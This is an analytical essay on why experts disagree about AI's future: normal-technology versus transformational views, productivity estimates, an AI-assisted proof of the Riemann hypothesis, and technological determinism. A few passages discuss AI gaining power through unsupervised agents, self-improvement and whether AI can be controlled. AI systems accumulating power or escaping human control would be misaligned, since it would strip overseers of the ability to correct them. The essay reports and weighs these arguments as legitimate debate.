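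That objection is right about the definition. The remaining question is whether the person in the team still contributes anything, and the answer can change over time, as it did in chess. Mathematics may be the next test. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with a few exceptions in narrow areas. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. That is hard to call a narrow exception, though Narayanan's account also predicts that people will work with AI as a tool.

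Narayanan and Kapoor (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) also distinguish two things that the word "intelligence" combines: *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *power*, which is the ability to change the world around it. A very capable system with no money, legal standing or access to anything important would have little power, and people decide how much of these to give it.

Patel agrees that intelligence and power are different things. He points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Patel adds that Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build an empire. A large population of capable AI systems could make a company or a country powerful even if no single system outwitted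 everyone. The LessWrong reply notes that powerful people hire physicists, and that AI systems will be able to hire people too.

The distinction means that AI smarter than people would not automatically be in charge of them. But it gives less reason to think that people will keep the power they have, since a company can hand it over gradually by letting agents spend money or change code unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will be possible to control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. They say this safety argument is largely separate from the economic one, so a reader can believe that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that anyone knows how to control it.

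### Whether self-improvement would change the picture

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their view did not depend on whether AI could recursively improve itself, because the bottlenecks were external, and that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this anyway. Their restated thesis applied "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". In a footnote, however, they wrote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved.

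In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made that caution part of the main argument by allowing an exception for a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He also told his audience to take self-improvement seriously and called it achievable in the lab, which differs sharply from "nowhere close".

He changed his mind less about the consequences of self-improvement. He argued that even if a company achieved it within a year, the usual conclusions would not follow automatically. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies any other. A system that tried thousands of small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked would count as self-improving, but he compares this to older software that already tunes AI models automatically. He distinguishes it from replacing the creativity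 of the hundreds of thousands of researchers who contribute to AI worldwide.

These statements are consistent as long as only the second kind of self-improvement could produce the discontinuity. But the two kinds lie on a continuum, and Narayanan hasn't said at what point he would give up the framework. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with work that a computer can check, such as making models faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled applied to well-defined tasks, so it doesn't contradict his view, but it makes his exception much more important than it looked in 2025.

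### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel memorial prize in 2024, also expects modest effects, but he gets there with a calculation. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, its effect on the whole economy is roughly

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

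Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In an article for Fortune (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade, with cost savings of about 14% on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 0.64%, close to his published estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over the whole ten years.

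Daron Acemoglu's view had changed little by 2026. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate of a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over ten years, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% or 1.5% higher as a result.

The answer depends heavily on the formula's inputs. A personal research note, *AI Economics* (2026), compares Acemoglu's inputs with an estimate Anthropic made from records of how people work with Claude.

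| | Acemoglu, 2024 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wages paid for tasks AI could help with | 18–19% | 18–20% |
| How much faster AI makes a task | 1.2–1.6 times | 9–12 times |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth using | About a quarter | No reduction, since people already use it |
| Productivity gain per year | 0.06 percentage points | 1.8 points, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments |

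Anthropic's baseline figure is 30 times Acemoglu's, and even the adjusted one is roughly 12 to 20 times as large, although both start with nearly the same share of the economy. The gap comes from their estimates of how much time AI saves and how often it is worth using. Acemoglu's speed-ups are probably too low, because they come from experiments in 2022 and 2023 with models that are now several generations old. Anthropic's are probably too high, since people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and conversation records don't include the time people spend checking the answers afterwards. Acemoglu similarly thinks that most research on AI and productivity concentrates too much on easy, well-defined tasks.

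National statistics have begun to look less consistent with Acemoglu's forecast. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average. If AI caused all of the extra growth, it added about as much in one year as Acemoglu expects it to add to GDP in ten. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, credits AI and describes a "J-curve", in which a transformative technology brings measurable returns only after a delay. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI in the revised figures.

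Evidence that AI is raising productivity is hard to find inside companies, though. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues, in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. One good year of productivity growth could have many causes, and even a real boom may not last. Krugman (2026) points out that the productivity boom that came with information technology faded disappointingly early.

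Acemoglu and Narayanan make similar forecasts for different reasons. Acemoglu thinks the main limit is what AI can do. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near. Narayanan thinks current models could transform the economy after a couple of decades of adaptation, and if AGI is defined that way, he is happy to say it is here. If AI becomes far more capable next year, Acemoglu will have a reason to raise his forecast, but Narayanan will still expect the speed of change to depend on how quickly the rest of society adapts. Digital Today reports that Acemoglu is watching AI agents in particular.

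### Ordinary adoption and the right to refuse

The historian Lee Vinsel studies how people adopt new tools. In November 2026 he told a conference of historians that adoption of generative AI had so far been "totally normal, and boring even". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) draws on decades of sociology to describe the usual pattern. Information about a tool spreads, often with hype that encourages people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until the tool is cheap, easy to use and obviously useful. They trust their own experience over anyone's promises, and they stop using the tool if it doesn't work for them.

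Vinsel thinks historians already know that AI tools are useful for research. He also acknowledges that many workers use AI because a manager decided they must, and that they experience it differently as a result.

His account is convincing about historians and most other users, but he summarises a general pattern rather than measuring the speed of AI adoption. He also describes people who choose tools for their own work, whereas the transformational argument depends on what happens inside a few AI companies. Historians could still be adopting chatbots in the usual way when an intelligence explosion began.

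In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much to the industry. She asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and their essay a year later. She doubts that AI has begun to work as advertised, and wonders whether people have merely got used to the false claims. She is equally impatient with "doomers", who in her view exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she also sees "normal technology" as another story of inevitable progress. Drawing on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America, she argues that technologies reflect the interests of the powerful, and that people can refuse them.

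Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject inevitability as firmly as she does. But their recommendations give her suspicion some basis. They agree with AI's boosters that the technology is not going away, and Narayanan's World Bank slides advise governments to "promote diffusion". The last stage of their framework is adaptation, so it offers little help to a school that would rather do without AI.

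## Is the dispute philosophical, empirical or social?

Experts may disagree about AI because they hold different philosophies of technology and history, because they lack good measurements, or because their opinions follow from their interests and temperaments. Reactions to the debate reflect these different explanations. Alexander calls his quarrel with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", METR has tried to measure part of what they disagree about, and Watters suspects that the phrase "normal technology" serves the industry. Which explanation is right matters because better data would do little to end a dispute about philosophy and even less to end one driven by financial interests.

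### Fisher and Severini's argument

The philosophical explanation has its fullest defence in *Making AI Inevitable*. Reduced to its steps, the argument that Fisher and Severini make is this:

1. Experts on the future of AI form two camps. Transformationalists expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics doubt that AI will live up to such expectations.
2. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts too but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are not worth making.
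3. Everyone who takes a position must answer three questions, if only by assumption: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what time frame suits technological predictions, and whether technology will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate.
4. Science cannot prove any of the answers on offer.
5. The camps therefore disagree mainly about history and technological change, and knowing how AI works is not enough to settle the matter.
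6. Governments should therefore consult a wider range of experts, including philosophers of history and science, epistemologists and political theorists.

A "strong" transformationalist is certain about the future of AI, whereas a "strong" sceptic is certain that nobody can be. The philosopher Margaret Boden, for example, rejects long-range thinking about AI because so many obstacles stand between current systems and AGI. This is an equally good reason to distrust *AI 2027* and a forecast that AI will take decades, so a government that listened only to strong sceptics would have no forecast.

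Science cannot prove any answer to Fisher and Severini's three questions, but the same is true of every forecast. Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will carry next year's traffic, yet they have excellent evidence that it will. Evidence bears on a question whenever it is more likely to turn up under one answer than under another. To show that the dispute is fundamentally philosophical, Fisher and Severini would need to show that no evidence bears on their questions, and they don't try. They conclude only that the debate "cannot simply be reduced to questions of empirics". They even accept that the public has reason to defer to technical experts on whether current methods can scale up, which is a large part of what the camps argue about.

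Data can help more with some of the three questions than with others. The right time frame is partly a choice about how to forecast. There are decades of statistics on the path of technology, which they picture as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. But the question about intelligence has changed most since they wrote.

### Whether machines can be intelligent

Fisher and Severini use the word "intelligence" in two ways. In their loose definition of AGI, it means performance on tasks, which anyone can test. When they discuss whether non-biological intelligence is possible, they require more than performance, since computers have long beaten people at heavy calculation. Intelligence in this second sense would involve reasoning and comprehension, and might also require solving the *frame problem*, the puzzle of how a mind tells what is relevant to its situation without working through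 an infinite list of rules. They ultimately call intelligence an abstract concept that depends on the observer's beliefs.

It may well be impossible to prove that a machine is intelligent in that richer sense, but a forecast doesn't need that proof. John Searle, one of their strong sceptics, imagined a man in a room who doesn't understand a word of Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer questions in it as well as a native speaker. Searle's point was that good answers don't require understanding, so the story gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a task. If the rulebook produced designs for computer chips, for example, the chips would work just as well without the man understanding them.

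AI produced a lot of empirical evidence during 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list some of it in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. In October, it released hundreds more results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of the October results came from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls calling that release "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

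On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, after running it through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

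These results bear on one of Fisher and Severini's reasons for doubting self-improving AI. They quote Acemoglu's 2024 argument that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance". He limited the claim to tasks where nobody has good information about the outcome they want. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker shows whether an answer is right. So the Riemann proof doesn't refute Acemoglu's claim about work such as management, but it does rule out a general law that AI can only repeat what people already do.

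Yudkowsky puts the boundary in almost the same place as Acemoglu, though they agree about very little else, and he finds it alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If he and Acemoglu are both right about the boundary, the open question is how much of AI research and the economy consists of work that can definitely be tested. People can find this out by studying laboratories and offices, regardless of their views about minds.

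The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, draws a calmer conclusion. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus reasons that an AGI would not have needed him. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An AI that needs this much guidance falls short of AGI on any demanding definition. But many of OpenAI's results needed only one prompt, so months of expert guidance can't be essential to everything AI does in mathematics.

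The physicist David Deutsch asks for more than correct answers. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, an essay from June 2026, describes his view that knowledge begins with a guess that nobody could derive from the existing data. A language model, he thinks, can only move fluently among ideas that people have already written down. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the Riemann proof contains such a guess. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like recombination on an inhuman scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities, on the other hand, speak of "the new ideas in this proof". Someone will have to read it to find out. (The written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the figure as 250,000, but according to Landymore (2026), in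 *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke.)

Some critics deny that the announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it. The association also doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was correct, a few hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities published their checks. People who study proofs to understand something have reason to be unhappy with this one, but their complaint is about what mathematics is for and doesn't support predictions about what AI will be unable to do.

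Whether AI can be conscious matters even less to the forecast. Cosmos Institute reports that the philosopher David Chalmers gives AI a 25% chance of being conscious within a decade, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth sees no plausible path to consciousness for language models. If they resolved their disagreement, people might have to treat AI systems very differently, but METR's figures for Anthropic would not change.

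In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocked the old dismissal that language models just string words together. He had to add a note explaining that he was being ironic. People can still call Claude a parrot, but they can no longer infer from the label a limit on what to expect from it.

### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists. They write that to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, someone must argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that history works in much the same way over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil's argument requires all of these claims. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires much less, since it doesn't depend on long-run acceleration.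 Sceptics often assume the constancy of history too. Expecting AI to spread as electricity did depends on that assumption, whereas *AI 2027* predicts a break with the past.

On their own account, every position has to answer the three questions, so an expert who tells a government to expect decades of gradual change should give reasons too. It can still be fair to ask more of transformationalists, as Dan Williams does by starting from a low prior. But a prior can rise as evidence comes in, and a low one doesn't mean sceptics win the argument whenever the question is unsettled.

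They also stress the burden because belief in AGI can be self-fulfilling. Companies and states that think AGI is coming will race to build it first. An episode in September 2026 fits this well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports the response of Samuel Marks, who still works there, that the people who work most closely on AI are the most alarmed, but competition keeps them working on it. This is a strong reason not to call AGI inevitable. It is not a reason to think AGI is far away, because if the belief is self-fulfilling, AGI will arrive.

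The advice to consult more kinds of expert is good, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the claim about proof. If nothing could count as evidence, a philosopher of history would have no better idea of the future than a programmer. But if past transitions are evidence, people who have studied them can improve the forecast. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the shortage of such people in the debate, because academics have tended to dismiss long-range questions about technology when they came from the tech industry.

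### Worldviews as bundles

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the dispute goes deeper than data, because each side has its own *worldview*, a set of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and readings of evidence that support one another. They call their own thesis almost tautological, but admit that the rival view can seem just as obvious to people who hold it. They doubt that anyone can build a consistent middle position by combining parts of each. They also accept that if they turn out to be wrong, their whole worldview will probably be wrong.

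The *AI 2027* forecasters often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. The two reply that it will look pretty much as it did in 2025. The forecasters then ask about 2035 or 2045, and consider it a defect that the normal-technology view offers no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the forecasters' worldview, because the normal-technology view leaves so much to human decisions.

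They had a similar misunderstanding with Alexander. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there was no particular reason for human brains to have evolved to be the best possible at forecasting. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't work out where they agreed and disagreed with him, because they count tools and training as part of human ability and he seemed to be talking about biology.

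This is a good description of people talking past each other, but it doesn't show that evidence can't help resolve their disagreement. The prediction about elections could be tested in a tournament between an AI and a trained team with ordinary software, and both sides of the dispute could agree beforehand on how to pick the winner. The beliefs in each bundle are also easier to separate than the metaphor suggests. Narayanan once thought researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI, and later called it achievable in the lab while keeping most of his framework.

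The normal-technology view is hard to test quickly because it concerns the effects of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow even if AI improves fast. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Their position is consistent, but any evidence against it has to come from firms, schools and governments, where it accumulates slowly.

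Cosmos Institute divides the debate more finely, into five disagreements. It calls them philosophical because nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the evidence "underdetermines the conclusion" and people fill the gap with other beliefs.

| Question | One answer | The rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models be conscious? | Yes, if they do what minds do | No, consciousness depends on being alive |
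| Should governments act in advance? | Yes, some mistakes are irreversible | No, institutions should learn from specific harms |
| Do more capable models come with better values? | To some extent, because they learn from human writing | No, any level of intelligence can have any goal |
| Can language models create new explanations? | Yes, discovery is a powerful kind of search | No, they recombine what people have written |
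| Will AI replace workers? | Yes, jobs are bundles of tasks | Mostly no, people will use it as a tool |

Only the last two of the five questions bear much on whether AI will transform society. The essay presents the fifth as a philosophical disagreement, but economists are already collecting data on it. People's answers to all five tend to be correlated, which the institute attributes to temperament. Some of the correlation may instead come from reasoning. Someone who thinks that minds are a kind of information processing has a reason to expect more computing power to produce more discoveries, even if they aren't optimistic by temperament.

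### The case for better measurement

People who favour the empirical explanation point out that the two sides disagree about the present as well as the future. Surprisingly, Narayanan and Kapoor make this case well. They find it remarkable that informed people can't agree on how fast AI is spreading, and argue that effort spent on prediction is misdirected until researchers get much better at measuring the present.

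Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example of a misleading comparison is a popular chart which shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. But Facebook was of little use until other people joined, and Netflix required a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a feature available, from diffusion. They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields.

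Kokotajlo's record suggests that measurement is most needed for AI's social effects. In 2021 he published an essay on what 2026 would look like. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but this gap is what one would expect on the normal-technology view.

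Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to locate the disagreement systematically. They used language models to analyze transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading figures in AI. They had the models break each guest's reasoning into premises, pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and look for premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers resolved a different one. The table lists the rest, which the researchers call root divergences.

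| Type of premise in dispute | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. They both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether superintelligence would arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure.

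The numbers are evidence against the idea that experts mostly disagree about values. Definitions matter even less, making up the remaining 4% or so in the first column. Koçak and colleagues are therefore fairly hopeful, since people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and test causal claims through research. Some causal claims can be tested this way, but nobody can safely test whether people would recover from the failure of a superintelligence.

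According to Koçak and colleagues, the debate over jobs depends mainly on whether technology will keep creating new work as it has in the past. They class this as a dispute about what will happen, but Fisher and Severini would see it as a dispute about history. A forecast can contain a philosophy of technological change, so the same disagreement can count as empirical in one study and philosophical in another. The study by Koçak and colleagues is also limited because podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and because it covers the dangers of AI and its effects on work and relationships, not the speed of change in general.

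Rival theories can predict the same data for years, which is a harder problem for the empirical explanation. In their 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, the two camps agreed that AI would work mostly as a normal tool until strong AGI appeared. They expected existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028 and AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. A result that both camps expect gives neither a reason to change its view. METR's November study was more useful because its result surprised one camp.

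Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that each side has become more certain about the speed of adoption as more evidence has come out. One reason, they suggest, is that people used to adopt a technology slowly as prices fell, but new AI features reach everyone at once, and everyone has to keep deciding whether to use them. This makes adoption feel like a tsunami even if most people decide against it, and people who feel this way are less critical of charts that confirm the feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor feel it too, and at first dismissed it as a cognitive bias.

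### Moods and motives

Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is a matter of mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini collect several similar explanations that people give for their opponents' views. Andreessen thinks the pessimists are either naive ideologues or opportunists, such as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres attribute techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

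Such charges were still common in 2026. Coxon wrote in his resignation message, "This is not a marketing stunt", but Solnit (2026) notes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people called it a PR stunt. The Association for Human Mathematics accused AI companies of using the Riemann hypothesis to publicize the superintelligence they want to build. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, writes of tech leaders' "eschatology", a word for religious beliefs about the end of the world. The other side has motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong critic thinks the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people, the critic included, would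 like it to be true.

Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern of opinions very well. Amodei and Zuckerberg both run companies that sell AI, but they disagreed about slowing down. Coxon gave up his job to deliver his warning. Andreessen invests in AI, so his charge of self-interest applies to him at least as well as to the people he accuses. Temperament can't easily explain why people change their minds. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 he moved them to earlier ones, as his group revised its estimates. It would be a coincidence if his mood had changed at the same times.

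Social explanations work better for groups, because people choose which groups to join and which surveys to answer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used expert surveys to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini note that people who think AGI is a meaningful topic are more likely to answer a survey about it. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Marks's remark about the people closest to the technology has the same problem. They may know something outsiders don't, or people who already expected AGI may have been more eager to work at Anthropic.

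None of this shows that anyone is wrong. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. Even if Hinton were depressed, AI could still be dangerous. Fisher and Severini work in a university department of government and conclude that the debate needs more political theorists, but where they work is no objection to their argument. Everyone in the dispute has some motive, so rejecting every motivated opinion would mean rejecting the correct one too.

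Motives matter more when a reader has to take someone's word. Anthropic had much to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and other people checked it with their own software. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman agrees with a critic who suspected that Hubinger had made the number up. The estimate depends on Hubinger's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced it. METR's study of Anthropic falls between these cases, since outsiders can read METR's reasoning but not the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

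## Does technology drive history, or do societies steer it?

*Technological determinism* is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines the shape of society. If it is true, laws and elections will make little difference to what AI does, so forecasters should study the technology itself. Otherwise, every forecast about AI is partly a guess about what people will decide. Historians and sociologists were debating this long before chatbots were in use, and most of them eventually rejected determinism, but many people who build AI still talk as if it were true.

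### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner split this remark into the questions of whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society.

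He thought that technology, at least the technology of production, develops in a fixed order. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead of what came before, and scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in 25 years. He explained the order by arguing that a society needs both the knowledge and the industries to apply it before it can take the next step. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because a useful engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy. Even James Watt and his partner struggled to make a piston fit.

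Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the question and that his evidence fell well short of proof. That evidence also supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. A technology cannot arrive before its prerequisites, but a society that has them all may still not adopt it. In one of his own examples, inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system took root in neither country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

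Heilbroner's answer about society was more cautious. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at the same place at the same time, and someone to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism". He expected the computer to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but said nobody could tell whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge of them. He also thought determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science produced new technology faster than governments learned to control it. Technology would have less influence on a society that controlled it better.

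The political scientist Bruce Bimber later pointed out that people use the word "determinism" for three different claims. His essay appeared in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), which also reprinted Heilbroner's.

- **Nomological:** given the laws of nature and the present state of the world, technology can develop in only one way, and society has to follow.
- **Normative:** people have let efficiency and productivity crowd out their other values, so technology seems to run by itself.
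- **Unintended consequences:** technologies have effects that nobody chose or foresaw.

Bimber thought only the nomological claim, that technology develops according to natural laws and forces social change, should be called technological determinism. He excluded the claim that technology dominates because society puts efficiency above other values, since a society could in principle change its values. He also excluded the claim that technology has unintended consequences, since wars and tax laws have them too.

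His distinction helps with Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject determinism and make that a core premise of the normal-technology view. Their reason is that the effects of a powerful technology emerge from how people use it, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. In September 2025 they noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had taken most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. This is some evidence against the nomological claim, but much weaker evidence that people are in control, since a society that can't foresee what a technology will do will also have trouble steering it.

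### Bicycles and power stations

Sociologists who rejected determinism wanted to show in detail how people shape machines. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker used the bicycle as one of their cases in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s partly because it was hard to ride, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called these different understandings of the same machine *interpretative flexibility*. The groups had different problems, so there was no single best design for engineers to discover, even though the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early version of the modern bicycle.

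The argument ended only when one design had solved enough of these problems for people to take it for granted, a stage called *closure*. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the bicycle emerged from a 19-year process with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres, and the groups that mattered most were women, elderly men and racing cyclists. The air tyre was first meant to stop vibration, and racers laughed at it until riders using it began to beat them.

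That last detail is a little hard for the theory to explain. Racers didn't negotiate over what the tyre meant for very long, because the ones who refused it lost. A later episode is just as hard for determinists to explain. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the world hour record on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals lying back. Cycling's governing body had the authority to write the rules, and it responded by banning recumbents from its races, so competition didn't reward the faster bicycle as it had the faster tyre. Most people still ride upright bicycles.

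The historian Thomas Hughes found both sides partly right. He studied electric power, which he regarded as a system that included banks and factories as well as generators. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought social pressures and what the science made possible together decided how such a system developed. He also proposed the idea of *technological momentum*, which The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* describes as a middle position between determinism and social construction. A young system is easy to redirect, but as it grows, it acquires sunk costs, trained staff and people whose income depends on it, which make it much harder to change. For instance, American cities that spread out around the car can't easily become dense and walkable.

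On this account, whether people can steer a technology depends on when they try. The account also implies that AI is becoming harder to steer with every data centre and every company that reorganises around it. People disagree about how much early choices matter, though. Some think electric cars could have won early in the twentieth century if investors had backed them, but batteries may have been too poor.

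### How competition narrows the choice

Allan Dafoe began a doctorate in one of the departments that had turned against determinism, and was surprised to hear that nobody serious believed in it. He wanted to explain patterns that last for centuries, such as the growth in civilisations' energy use. In 2015 he proposed a mechanism for them. He described it ten years later to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was working on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

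The mechanism starts with groups that are free to do what they like with a new technology. Some adopt it and others don't. If it makes the adopters richer or better armed, they have more resources to defend and spread their way of life, and their neighbours must copy them or lose land and customers to them. Over time the surviving societies grow alike in whatever ways competition rewards, although nobody planned this and each group had a real choice at the start. An old argument against determinism was that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

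This would explain why scholars reach such different conclusions. Those who study particular decisions find people acting on ideas and interests, while those who study whole civilisations find trends that no one seems able to stop. Dafoe compares the first group to scientists who may be right about how wind makes ripples but are wrong to dismiss a colleague's claim that the Moon causes the tides.

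His main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century, he says, the ruling shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from America with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could from Western industry.

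Dafoe overstates how completely Japan forgot about guns, since farmers kept them to protect their crops and some domains continued to teach gunnery. The larger pattern holds up better. But Japan's choice still mattered, because generations lived under it for two centuries. It lasted that long because the sea protected Japan, and rivals took a long time to become strong enough to overcome that protection.

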